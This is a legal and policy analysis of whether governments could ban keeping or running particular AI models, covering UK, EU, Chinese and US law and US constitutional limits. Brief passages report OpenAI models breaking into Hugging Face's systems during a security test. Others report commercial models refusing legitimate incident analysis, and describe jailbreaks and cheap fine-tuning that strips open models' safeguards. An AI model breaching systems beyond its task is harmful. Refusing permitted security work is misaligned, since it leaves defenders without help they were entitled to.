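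The section makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for creating abuse images or facilitating their creation, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines "thing" to include a program, information in electronic form and a service. Model weights are clearly information in electronic form. So is a LoRA, a much smaller add-on file that changes how a model behaves when loaded with it. Someone who had an ordinary image model and an illegal LoRA could be prosecuted for the LoRA alone.

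Running the generator is not a separate offence, but anyone who runs one on their own computer normally possesses it too. A person who uses somebody else's illegal service may not possess the generator, but they commit an older offence as soon as they make an image with it.

Prosecutors don't have to show that the accused planned to use the generator. The accused has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect, or that they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover work to prevent, detect or investigate crime, work for criminal proceedings, the intelligence agencies, and the online safety work of Ofcom, the communications regulator.

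The section has no general defence of having a legitimate reason, although English law gives that defence to people accused of possessing the images themselves. A university researcher who wanted to study these models would have to get permission or show that the work helped to prevent or detect crime. Another part of the act lets ministers authorise organisations to possess image generators for purposes such as testing what the generators can do.

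The offence carries up to five years in prison. In England and Wales, anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must also register as a sex offender. The law covers offences committed abroad by British citizens and companies, and company directors are personally liable if they consented to the offence.

Internet services have much more protection than individuals. A service does not commit the offence by carrying the file across its network, or by storing a user's upload without knowing what it is. Once it knows, it has to remove the file or block access promptly. A model-sharing website therefore doesn't have to inspect every upload under this law, but it has a strong reason to act on a complaint. The law should work fairly well against public download pages, but not against copies people have already downloaded.

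### General models that people could misuse

The offence covers only models "made or adapted for use" in creating abuse images. A general image model may be able to produce such images, but its developer normally made it to produce pictures of almost anything. The government's factsheet confirms that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images. A user who makes an abuse image with an unaltered general model commits a crime, but the model stays legal.

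The section is worded a little more broadly than the government describes it, because it does not require abuse images to be the model's only or main purpose. If a hobbyist fine-tuned a model on adult pornography and also removed its safety filters, the model could then produce illegal images, but prosecutors would still have to prove that somebody had adapted it for that use. Removing only the filter that blocked sexual images of children would be strong evidence of this, while removing every filter at once would prove much less, because people do that for many reasons.

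Two models with the same abilities can therefore differ in legal status because of how people made them. This test suits image generators, since a file name, a sales listing or a folder of training pictures will often reveal the purpose. It would be of little use against a general-purpose model that a government considered dangerous because it could, for example, help with a biological weapon. A law against such a model would have to name it or define it by what it can do.

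### Whether anyone can be charged yet

The British offence had not come into force by late August 2026, according to the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The act became law in April, but section 255 lets the home secretary set the starting date for England and Wales, and lets the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland set the dates for similar offences there. Nobody can be prosecuted for having a generator before the offence starts. If it has started since August, any case would be very recent, and none is widely known.

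Ministers moved faster on "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate pictures of real people. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* briefing lists the measures on these tools among the first to take effect, on June 29. The Home Office published police guidance in October, titled *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The offence of making or supplying these tools doesn't cover possession, so it doesn't show how police would enforce a possession ban.

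### Hacking tools

Legislatures faced the problem of dual-use software long before AI models. A password-guessing program can help a hacker break in, but it can also help a company find its weak passwords first. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty, called for countries to criminalise tools designed or adapted primarily for hacking, but only when the person involved intended them to be used for a crime. It excluded authorised security testing.

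Britain's law on hacking tools depends mainly on the person's state of mind. Since 2008, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 has made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or obtain any "article", including programs and data, intending that somebody use it for hacking, or to supply one believing that somebody is likely to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Simply having a hacking tool is not an offence under the section, so a security tester can keep a collection of them.

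The "likely" test worried security companies, because anyone who publishes a popular testing tool knows that some criminals will download it. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the tool was developed solely for hacking, whether legitimate shops sell it, and whether many people use it lawfully.

Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, added in 2007, also bans making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes, if the person is preparing such a crime. The maximum sentence was one year in prison and is now two. Some German researchers took their tools offline when the law passed. A computer magazine filed a complaint against the government's IT security office for pointing people to a password cracker, but prosecutors declined to pursue it.

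In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court settled much of the uncertainty. It rejected complaints from three people who used such tools, because it found that the law did not threaten them. The court reasoned that the law covers a program only if someone developed or altered it for a criminal purpose, and not merely because it is suitable for crime. That purpose must also show outwardly, for example in how the program works or how its author advertises it. Someone who uses actual malware to test a customer's defences commits no offence, because they are not preparing a crime.

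Neither country seems to use its law much. British prosecutors usually bring a few dozen cases a year under the entire Computer Misuse Act, and only some involve section 3A. The best-known defendants were sellers. Adam Mudd, a teenager whose customers used his program for more than 1.7 million attacks on websites and other targets, went to prison in 2017. Germany's police statistics combine section 202c with the theft and interception of data, so they don't show how many cases concern only a tool. Prosecutors who can prove that somebody used a program to break into a computer have little need to charge that person with possessing it.

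Because these laws require a criminal purpose, they do not penalize professionals. A ban on running a particular AI model for any purpose would lack that safeguard.

### Restrictions on use in the EU and China

Other laws restrict certain uses of any model. The EU's AI Act bans certain practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). The ban covers using a system as well as selling it, so a company that runs an open-weight model on its own server has to comply. The duties on users don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

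In China, every public-facing AI service has to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it launches. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Because the requirement applies to services, it also doesn't cover a person experimenting with an unregistered model at home.

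### American rules on exports and imports

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published an export control rule that would have required companies to get a licence to send certain model weights abroad if training the model had taken at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. But *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded any model whose weights the developer had published. The rule also excluded unpublished models weaker than the best open-weight one.

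The exclusions made sense for an export rule, because foreigners could already download the excluded models or better ones. They also let a developer avoid the rule entirely by publishing the weights. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

In January 2025, shortly after a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that was closer to a ban on Chinese models. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China. Illegal imports would carry the penalties set by export control law, which are up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation.

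Downloading weights from a Chinese server could plausibly count as importing them, so a hobbyist might have faced these penalties. But the bill doesn't expressly prohibit keeping or running a model that is already in the country. The import ban would have started 180 days after the bill became law, leaving people about six months to download models first. Congress has not passed the bill.

Several states, including Texas, New York and Virginia, barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. These bans were much like an employer's rules on what staff may install on work computers, and residents could still use DeepSeek on their own devices.

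### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed how quickly it could stop a model that one company controlled. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the American AI company Anthropic received a directive requiring a licence to export its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the US (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026).

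The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Graylin and Rosenwasser attribute it to a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, in this case those against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they needed to be able to check where their users came from.

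It was the first time the US had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one. The legal basis was open to question because customers received only the model's answers, never its weights, and the department had previously advised that letting people use software on a remote server does not export the software. No court had to decide the point because the department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

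The directive worked because Anthropic ran the models itself or through a few cloud partners. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 in May, the directive would have achieved much less, because anyone who had already downloaded them, inside or outside the United States, could have kept using the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can remove a published model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, so the developer could not have fixed the jailbreak in their copies.

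The law would also have been an obstacle. US export rules generally don't apply to software that its owner has published for anyone to download, although encryption and gun files are partial exceptions. And an American who runs a downloaded model at home isn't exporting anything. To make that illegal, Congress would have to create a possession or use offence that applied to everyone, or the government would have to find an existing power that covered it.

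The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a deliberate reply to the American order. The advertising may well have been a reply, but Z.ai must have trained the model before the order existed. They argue more convincingly that a sudden loss of access gives foreign customers a reason to prefer a model they can run themselves. If so, the ability to switch off hosted models may push some users towards open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are downloaded.

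### The dispute over Kimi K3

A few weeks later, the argument moved to downloadable weights. In mid-July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and promised to publish the weights on July 27. One independent index ranked it third in the world. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of restricted foreign organisations, were possible. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) interpreted these statements as a coordinated signal that the administration would act.

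According to Lawfare, there was also talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. None of these measures bans running a model, and their effects on a person who already had the file would differ.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | Effect on a copy already at home |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone supplying the listed company with American goods, software or technology | None |
| Financial sanctions | Americans who deal with the company | Unclear |
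| Liability for hosts | Download sites and cloud providers | None, though new copies would be harder to get |
| Hawley's import ban | Anyone bringing Chinese AI technology into the US | No express ban on keeping or running it |

Sanctions are the hardest to assess. They would normally bar an American from paying Moonshot for its hosted service. It is much less clear that running a free file downloaded months earlier counts as dealing with Moonshot.

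The U.S. government has banned foreign software before without punishing its users. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus program to Americans, and from updating existing copies after September 29. It told existing users that they would not face penalties for continuing to use the program. Antivirus software soon becomes nearly useless without updates, so most users had a good reason to switch. A downloaded AI model, by contrast, keeps working as well as it did when it was new, although newer models may make it less attractive.

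American companies were divided over the Chinese models. According to Uren, a source close to the administration told the news site Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobbied for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Both sides had money at stake, because free models take customers from companies that sell access to their own, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

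Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that open-weight models discourage investment in the most advanced AI. But Ball doubted that distillation could explain how good Kimi K3 was. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that Ball misunderstood how markets create value. It also argued that policymakers should keep a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread.

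Hugging Face had just provided an example of such defensive use. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the attack commands looked like a hacking attempt. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Uren cited this case in opposing an outright ban on foreign open-weight models. Unless it exempted security work, a ban on running GLM-5.2 would have made the investigation a crime.

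Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* called a ban a terrible idea but argued that developers of open-weight models should have the same duties to reduce risks as everybody else. Just Security objected to export controls on open models because developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the US.

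By early December, the dispute had not produced a federal ban on downloading or running Chinese models, and Hugging Face, an American company, was offering K3.1 Pro's weights to the public. China could still restrict the supply of new models. Uren noted reports that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese AI, and suspected that it would not tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards for long.

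The broadest American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it is not specifically about China. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. If that is right, some downloadable models might have the forbidden traits. The bill seems to be aimed mainly at the companies that build such systems, and outlawing a type of system does not in itself settle whether keeping a copy at home is a crime. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

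## Would courts allow a ban on code that people keep and run at home?

If a legislature made it a crime to keep or run a particular AI model, someone would soon challenge the law in court. In the United States, challengers would rely mainly on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches. American courts would probably uphold a carefully written ban on publishing dangerous model weights. It is harder to predict how they would rule on bans on possession or use, and no appeals court seems to have ruled on either for AI models.

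### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

In a free-speech case about code, a court asks whether the First Amendment applies to the code and, if it does, whether the government can justify the restriction. Code can therefore count as speech and still be illegal to publish.

The justification the government needs depends on the kind of law. If no speech is involved, almost any rational reason will do. A law that targets speech because of its message faces strict scrutiny, which means it must be the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny applies when a law restricts speech only as a side effect of regulating something else. The government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict substantially more speech than necessary. A nighttime limit on loudspeaker volume would probably pass,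 but a ban on all loudspeakers might not.

In 2025 the Supreme Court applied this middle standard to a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages before showing them sexual material. According to D'Agostino and Henning (2025), in *Developments in Constitutional Law*, the Court chose that standard because the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally, and it upheld the law.

The main rulings on code came from disputes over encryption exports and DVD unlocking. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission to share either the source code or his paper describing the method. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority said cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians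 use equations. It gave no opinion on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. The dissenting judge considered encryption source code a tool for building things.

The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government changed its export rules before the rehearing, so the larger panel never ruled. People still cite *Bernstein* as the case that established code as speech, but the withdrawn opinion has no legal force.

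Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. In their view, the code's function mattered only in deciding whether the government could justify its rule. They called for intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules on encryption met that standard.

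In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), a case about the film-decryption program DeCSS, the Second Circuit held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, but that code one programmer writes for another to read normally is. That includes object code, since some people can understand it. The court still upheld the ban on posting DeCSS under intermediate scrutiny, because the statute applied to the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a film, not to anything a reader might learn from the code.

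### The Third Circuit's decision on gun files

On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit rejected Defense Distributed's challenge to New Jersey's ban on distributing printable gun files. Writing for a unanimous panel, Judge Krause agreed that some code is speech but held that "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent is not. Under the ruling, anyone who invokes the First Amendment to challenge a restriction on code must show that the specific use being restricted involves communicating ideas.

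The opinion rejects *Junger*'s comparison with music. Krause reasoned that playing music is always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. Using an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, Krause observed that kicking someone in the shins communicates the concept very well, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. If conveying information were enough for constitutional protection, laws against distributing ransomware would be in doubt. Krause also cited rulings on navigation charts, which courts have treated as tools, like a compass, even though they contain a lot of information.

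Judges in the Third Circuit now have to consider five things: the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code; how people use it; who is communicating through it, and with whom or what; whether it is meant to perform a function, express an idea or both; and what it communicates, if anything. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal commentary, describes this as a new test and a significant contribution to First Amendment law. The court's opinion doesn't explain what to do when the factors conflict.

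The panel never applied the test to an actual gun file, because the company lost over missing detail in its complaint, the filing that starts a lawsuit. The company had grouped together files that were ready for a printer, files that weren't, and plain text about gun laws, which New Jersey doesn't ban. It claimed that every file expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter" but didn't explain what any particular file communicated. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add that detail, and it declined.

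The Second Amendment Foundation, a co-plaintiff, complained in *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026) that the dismissal was largely based on legal technicalities. This is partly true, but the plaintiffs could have avoided the problem by amending the complaint. Another publisher with a more specific complaint might get further. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, if judges find it expressive.

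Defense Distributed also argued that the statute was unconstitutionally vague. A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits. New Jersey bans files that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun, and the company objected that one programmer might be able to use a file that another could not. Krause replied that the statute covers only certain digital models, and that whether a model can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, even if the model has other uses. If the answer is unclear in a particular case, the prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model can do so.

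A ban that named Kimi K3.1 Pro would easily satisfy this reasoning, at least for unaltered copies. A ban on any model that "may be used" to develop a biological weapon would be much easier to challenge. A gun file either produces a gun part or it doesn't, but how much a general-purpose model helps depends on what the user asks, what they already know and which other software they have. The legislature could reduce the problem by specifying a test and a passing score.

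### The petition to the Supreme Court

In August 2026, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Blackman and Flores (2026) argue for the company in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Third Circuit's rule conflicts with *Junger*. They think a court should consider what code does when deciding whether the government may regulate it, not when deciding whether the First Amendment applies. They also point out that gun files don't run by themselves, since printing a gun takes other software, materials and human judgment. They add that the Third Circuit's test is already spreading, citing a federal judge in Florida who adopted the five factors two weeks after the ruling and refused a temporary order to a plaintiff whose complaint lacked the necessary facts.

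New Jersey initially waived its right to respond to the petition. The justices requested a response on September 24, which usually means at least one of them is interested, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. As of December 2, the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, showed no decision on whether to hear the case. The Court turns down the great majority of petitions. The petitioners also ask whether the New Jersey court should have returned the case to Texas, so the justices could take the case and rule only on where it should be heard.

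### Whether model weights are speech

Model weights fit these precedents badly, because even experts can't read them. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) illustrates this by printing the short source code for a toy model next to the model's weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but a skilled engineer would learn nothing from looking at the weights, which are a block of decimal numbers. A real model has billions of these numbers, and people have to run the model or analyse it with other software to find out what they do.

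Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, concludes that model weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine, so there is no reason to presume that distributing them is protected. He accepts that the research papers and the source code used to develop a model have a much stronger claim to protection.

Civil-society groups disagree. In a comment to the US government, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led other organisations and academics in warning that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights implicate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein recounts that the groups relied on the source code cases and argued that such controls could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

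The scientific argument is the more persuasive of the two. Researchers often publish weights so that others can check their results or look for flaws, and a written description of a model is a poor substitute. Rozenshtein considers a related objection, that weights resemble raw scientific data such as seismograph readings, and that a ban on publishing those readings would look like censorship. He answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, while they use seismograph readings to learn about earthquakes.

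This is a good answer for most downloads, but not all. Under the Third Circuit's factors, a laboratory that released a small model so that other scientists could study how it represents grammar would have a plausible claim. The file's technical nature would count against the claim, but the recipients, the purpose and the way the recipients used the file would count in its favour. A company that released the same kind of file as a free office assistant would have a much weaker case. Because the test depends on context, it has the awkward result that two people could publish similar files with different constitutional rights.

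### A ban on publishing

A ban on publishing weights would probably survive even if a court treated them as speech, because a law aimed at what a model can do would normally face only intermediate scrutiny. Preventing biological attacks is plainly an important interest. The publisher's best argument would be that the ban fits that interest poorly. A ban on one model that had failed a safety test would be fairly easy to defend, but a ban on every open-weight model above a certain size would be harder to defend because it would also cover many harmless ones.

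The publisher could also argue that the ban would achieve nothing if foreign websites already offered the file, since intermediate scrutiny requires the government to show that a law will directly and materially reduce a real harm. But the trial judge in the DeCSS case was not persuaded by this kind of argument, and the government would only have to show some reduction in the harm.

The Supreme Court's TikTok decision is the closest recent precedent for restricting a Chinese product. In January 2025 the justices unanimously upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. They assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted that the government wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users. That reason would not easily apply to a self-hosted model, which can run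 without sending anything to its developer. The government would need evidence of some other danger, such as hidden sabotage or help with cyberattacks.

A licensing system could be more vulnerable in court than an outright ban. The *Bernstein* panel objected to the export rules partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse permission, with no firm deadline and no review by a judge. If officials decided case by case who could publish weights, a court that considered weights speech would want the safeguards that the export rules lacked.

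If a law named a single company's model, the company might also claim that Congress was punishing it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The antivirus company Kaspersky made that claim when Congress banned its products from federal computers. It lost on appeal in 2018 because the judges considered the law a security measure rather than a punishment.

### A ban on possession

People have stronger rights over what they keep at home. In the 1960s, police in Georgia searched Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal betting and found three reels of obscene film. The state convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), although the First Amendment doesn't generally protect obscenity. The Court explained that the government "has no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house," what to read or watch.

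*Stanley* protects keeping obscene material but not acquiring it. In the following years the Court held that people had no right to buy it, import it for their own use or carry it across state lines. By analogy, Congress could ban every way of obtaining a model and still be unable to punish people who already had it.

The Court made an exception in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), a case about a man who had four sexual photographs of adolescents at home. The justices reasoned that Ohio wanted to protect the children in such pictures by destroying the market for the pictures, not to control the man's mind. They also reasoned that the pictures were a permanent record of the abuse. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images because producing them involved no real child. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law, which covers drawings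 and computer images only if they are obscene or meet a similar test.

A case involving an AI model has tested that law. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, allegedly installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and made hundreds of realistic sexual images of children who did not exist. Prosecutors say he sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with sending them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge.

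On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit agreed that the government could not prosecute Anderegg for merely keeping the images at home. Lee (2026) explained in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that the images were obscene but showed no real child, so *Stanley* applied and *Osborne* did not. The government argued that offenders use such images to groom children, that the images make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real ones, and that realistic fakes make it harder to prosecute people who have real pictures. Lee replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002.

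The government also argued that *Stanley* was different because Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet and his computer had crossed state lines. The judges were not persuaded, because Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too.

Lee expressed unease about the result in a separate opinion, which one of the other two judges joined. Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance and noted research that found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If demand for AI images encouraged demand for real ones as training material, the reasoning in *Osborne* might apply. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also urges the justices to clarify the law. For now, the ruling binds only federal courts in Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana.

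*Anderegg* protects a person's pictures but does not establish a right to keep the model that made them. *Stanley* concerns the freedom to read and watch, which is not how people use a weights file. A footnote in *Stanley* also says that the decision doesn't affect laws against possessing narcotics, firearms or stolen goods, and that there may be compelling reasons to ban possession even of some recorded materials, such as defence information that could injure the United States. A government that wanted to ban a model that could help with weapons would certainly quote that footnote.

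The owner of the model would reply that it is more like a library than a gun, because its output is text and people use it to get information. One of the main practical reasons for a possession offence is that possession is easier to prove than use. If a court accepted the library comparison, that reason would count against the ban, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech. Prosecutors would then have to show that keeping the model was dangerous in itself, for example because thieves could copy it.

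A court would probably treat the weights of a demonstrably dangerous model as a tool and allow a possession offence, especially one that required knowledge and exempted researchers. That outcome is much less certain for an ordinary chatbot that Congress banned because it was Chinese. *Stanley* protects the home, so it would offer little help to a business running a model on its office server or a person keeping the file in rented cloud storage.

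The Constitution also forbids Congress to punish people for acts that were legal at the time. Congress could not punish someone for downloading a file before the ban, but it could require everyone to delete the file by a set date, because keeping it after that date would be a new offence.

### A ban on running

Running a model at home looks like the easiest of the three acts to ban, because it is conduct rather than speech. The Second Circuit held that commands to a computer are never speech, and under the Third Circuit's test, a person who loads weights into an inference engine is communicating with a machine. Congress would also have the power to ban it. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to prohibit marijuana that patients grew at home for their own medical use, as part of regulating the national market. A model downloaded from another state or country has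 a more obvious connection to interstate commerce than marijuana grown at home.

But people run language models to read, write and learn, so a ban on use could interfere with speech even if the weights themselves are not speech. Rozenshtein, who rejects a general right to distribute weights, concedes this. He compares a model to a video game, which the government couldn't ban even if the First Amendment doesn't protect its machine code. He thinks the point has limited importance because most people use models in the cloud and don't need the weights. A ban on self-hosting one model would similarly leave people free to use another, which would help the government under intermediate scrutiny.

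The hardest question would be whether the government was banning the model for its actions or for the content of its answers. A law against running a model that can break into computers by itself would resemble a law against using burglary tools, and a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny or none. If the danger is that people could learn from the model how to culture a virus, the harm comes from the content of its answers. A challenger could then demand strict scrutiny, and would point out that books on virology are legal. The government would reply that a book can't answer follow-up questions or correct a reader's mistakes, and that no interest is more compelling than preventing mass killing. With good evidence, the government might well win under either standard. It would almost certainly lose if it banned a model for producing political propaganda.

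Anderegg can't face trial for keeping the images at home, but he still faces a charge of producing them on his own laptop. The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether the production charge was constitutional, because the government had appealed only on the possession charge. If the production charge stands, the law would punish Anderegg for using the model to make pictures he was entitled to keep.

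### Limits on searching the home

Even under a valid ban, police could not search people's computers at will. To search a home, they normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that evidence of a crime is in that particular place. Owning a powerful graphics card or an inference engine would not be enough to show probable cause, since both have lawful uses.

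Police can also need a warrant to scan a home from outside. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana under hot lamps. They pointed a thermal imager at his home from the street and saw that part of it was unusually warm, which helped them get a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the scan was itself a search and needed a warrant. The rule covers devices that the public doesn't generally use, when they reveal details of a home that police could otherwise have learned only by going inside. It would presumably apply to a sensor that detected the heat or electromagnetic signals of a computer running a banned model.

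Electricity records are less well protected. In 2011 the Eighth Circuit allowed police to obtain a suspect's ordinary usage records from the power company without a warrant, because the company already had them. The public utility in Naperville, Illinois, collected much more detailed data, using smart meters to measure each home's consumption every 15 minutes, which can reveal when people are at home and which appliances they use. In 2018 the Seventh Circuit held that collecting this data was a search. It allowed the search because the utility was managing its grid and not looking for crime, but warned that it might decide differently if the readings were more frequent or the police had easier access.

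For years, Sacramento's public utility searched customers' smart-meter data for signs of cannabis growing and passed tips to the police. A California judge ordered the programme to end in November 2025 because it violated a state privacy statute. Searching meter data for home AI servers would face the same objection in California, though the ruling doesn't bind courts in other states.

People who expose their activities to others lose much of this protection. Appeals courts have repeatedly held that police need no warrant to look at files that someone shares publicly over a peer-to-peer network. A download site's records could also give police the name or internet address of someone who downloaded a model. But if the download happened before the ban, the record would show a legal act, and police would need some reason to believe that the person still had the file.

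### The European position

European courts would spend less time on whether code counts as speech and more on whether the ban goes too far, because the European Convention on Human Rights explicitly allows governments to limit the relevant rights. Article 10 protects the freedom to give and receive information, and Article 8 protects private life, the home and correspondence. A government can restrict either right if the restriction has a clear legal basis, serves a legitimate aim such as public safety, and is proportionate.

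Europe has no equivalent of *Stanley*. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a complaint from Ulla Karttunen, a Finnish artist convicted of possessing and distributing child abuse images. She had downloaded and exhibited them to criticise how easy they were to find. The court found the conviction proportionate, partly because the Finnish courts had imposed no punishment. Gullon-Scott (2026) notes in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that *Anderegg* rests on constitutional rules with no real counterpart in the United Kingdom. British judges can declare that an act of Parliament violates the European Convention on Human Rights, but they can't strike it down.

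Proportionality still gives people some protection in their homes. In *Buck v. Germany* (2005), the European court found that police had violated Article 8 by searching a man's home and business over a speeding offence that his son was suspected of committing. A raid on somebody suspected only of running a banned model to write emails might also be disproportionate. Mass monitoring would be even harder to justify. In 2009 the Dutch Senate refused to make smart meters compulsory after a study warned that frequent readings could violate Article 8, and the government had to let households decline them.

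## Can a banned model be recognised, and can anyone tell that it is running?

Experts who have a model's weights can usually tell which model it was derived from, even after someone has compressed or retrained it. This is harder from its answers alone. If the owner runs the model on a home computer and keeps its answers private, outsiders may see no sign that it is running.

### What the law could name

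A law could define the banned model by its file, its family, its abilities or the amount of computation that went into training it.

| Definition | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A file, listed by its hash | Exact copies | Every altered copy, including compressed ones |
| A model family, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and its derivatives | Altered copies, if experts can show where they came from | Equally capable models from other developers |
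| A capability, such as a score on a hacking test | Any model that reaches the score, whoever made it | Abilities that the test failed to bring out |
| An amount of training computation | Models that took a great deal of arithmetic to train | Small models that are dangerous anyway |

A ban on particular weights would most naturally name a model and its derivatives, but the legislature would have to decide what counts as a derivative. People can merge two models by averaging their weights, and a merged model might be 5% banned and 95% lawful. The legislature would also have to decide whether distilled models count, since they may contain none of the banned model's weights.

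A capability definition would cover new models automatically, but the result would depend on which version the examiners test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) refused roughly 95% of the requests its safeguards were supposed to stop. Removing most of that protection cost an estimated $4,400 and cut the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%. Ordinary owners also can't test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, so the government would have to publish a list of models that failed.

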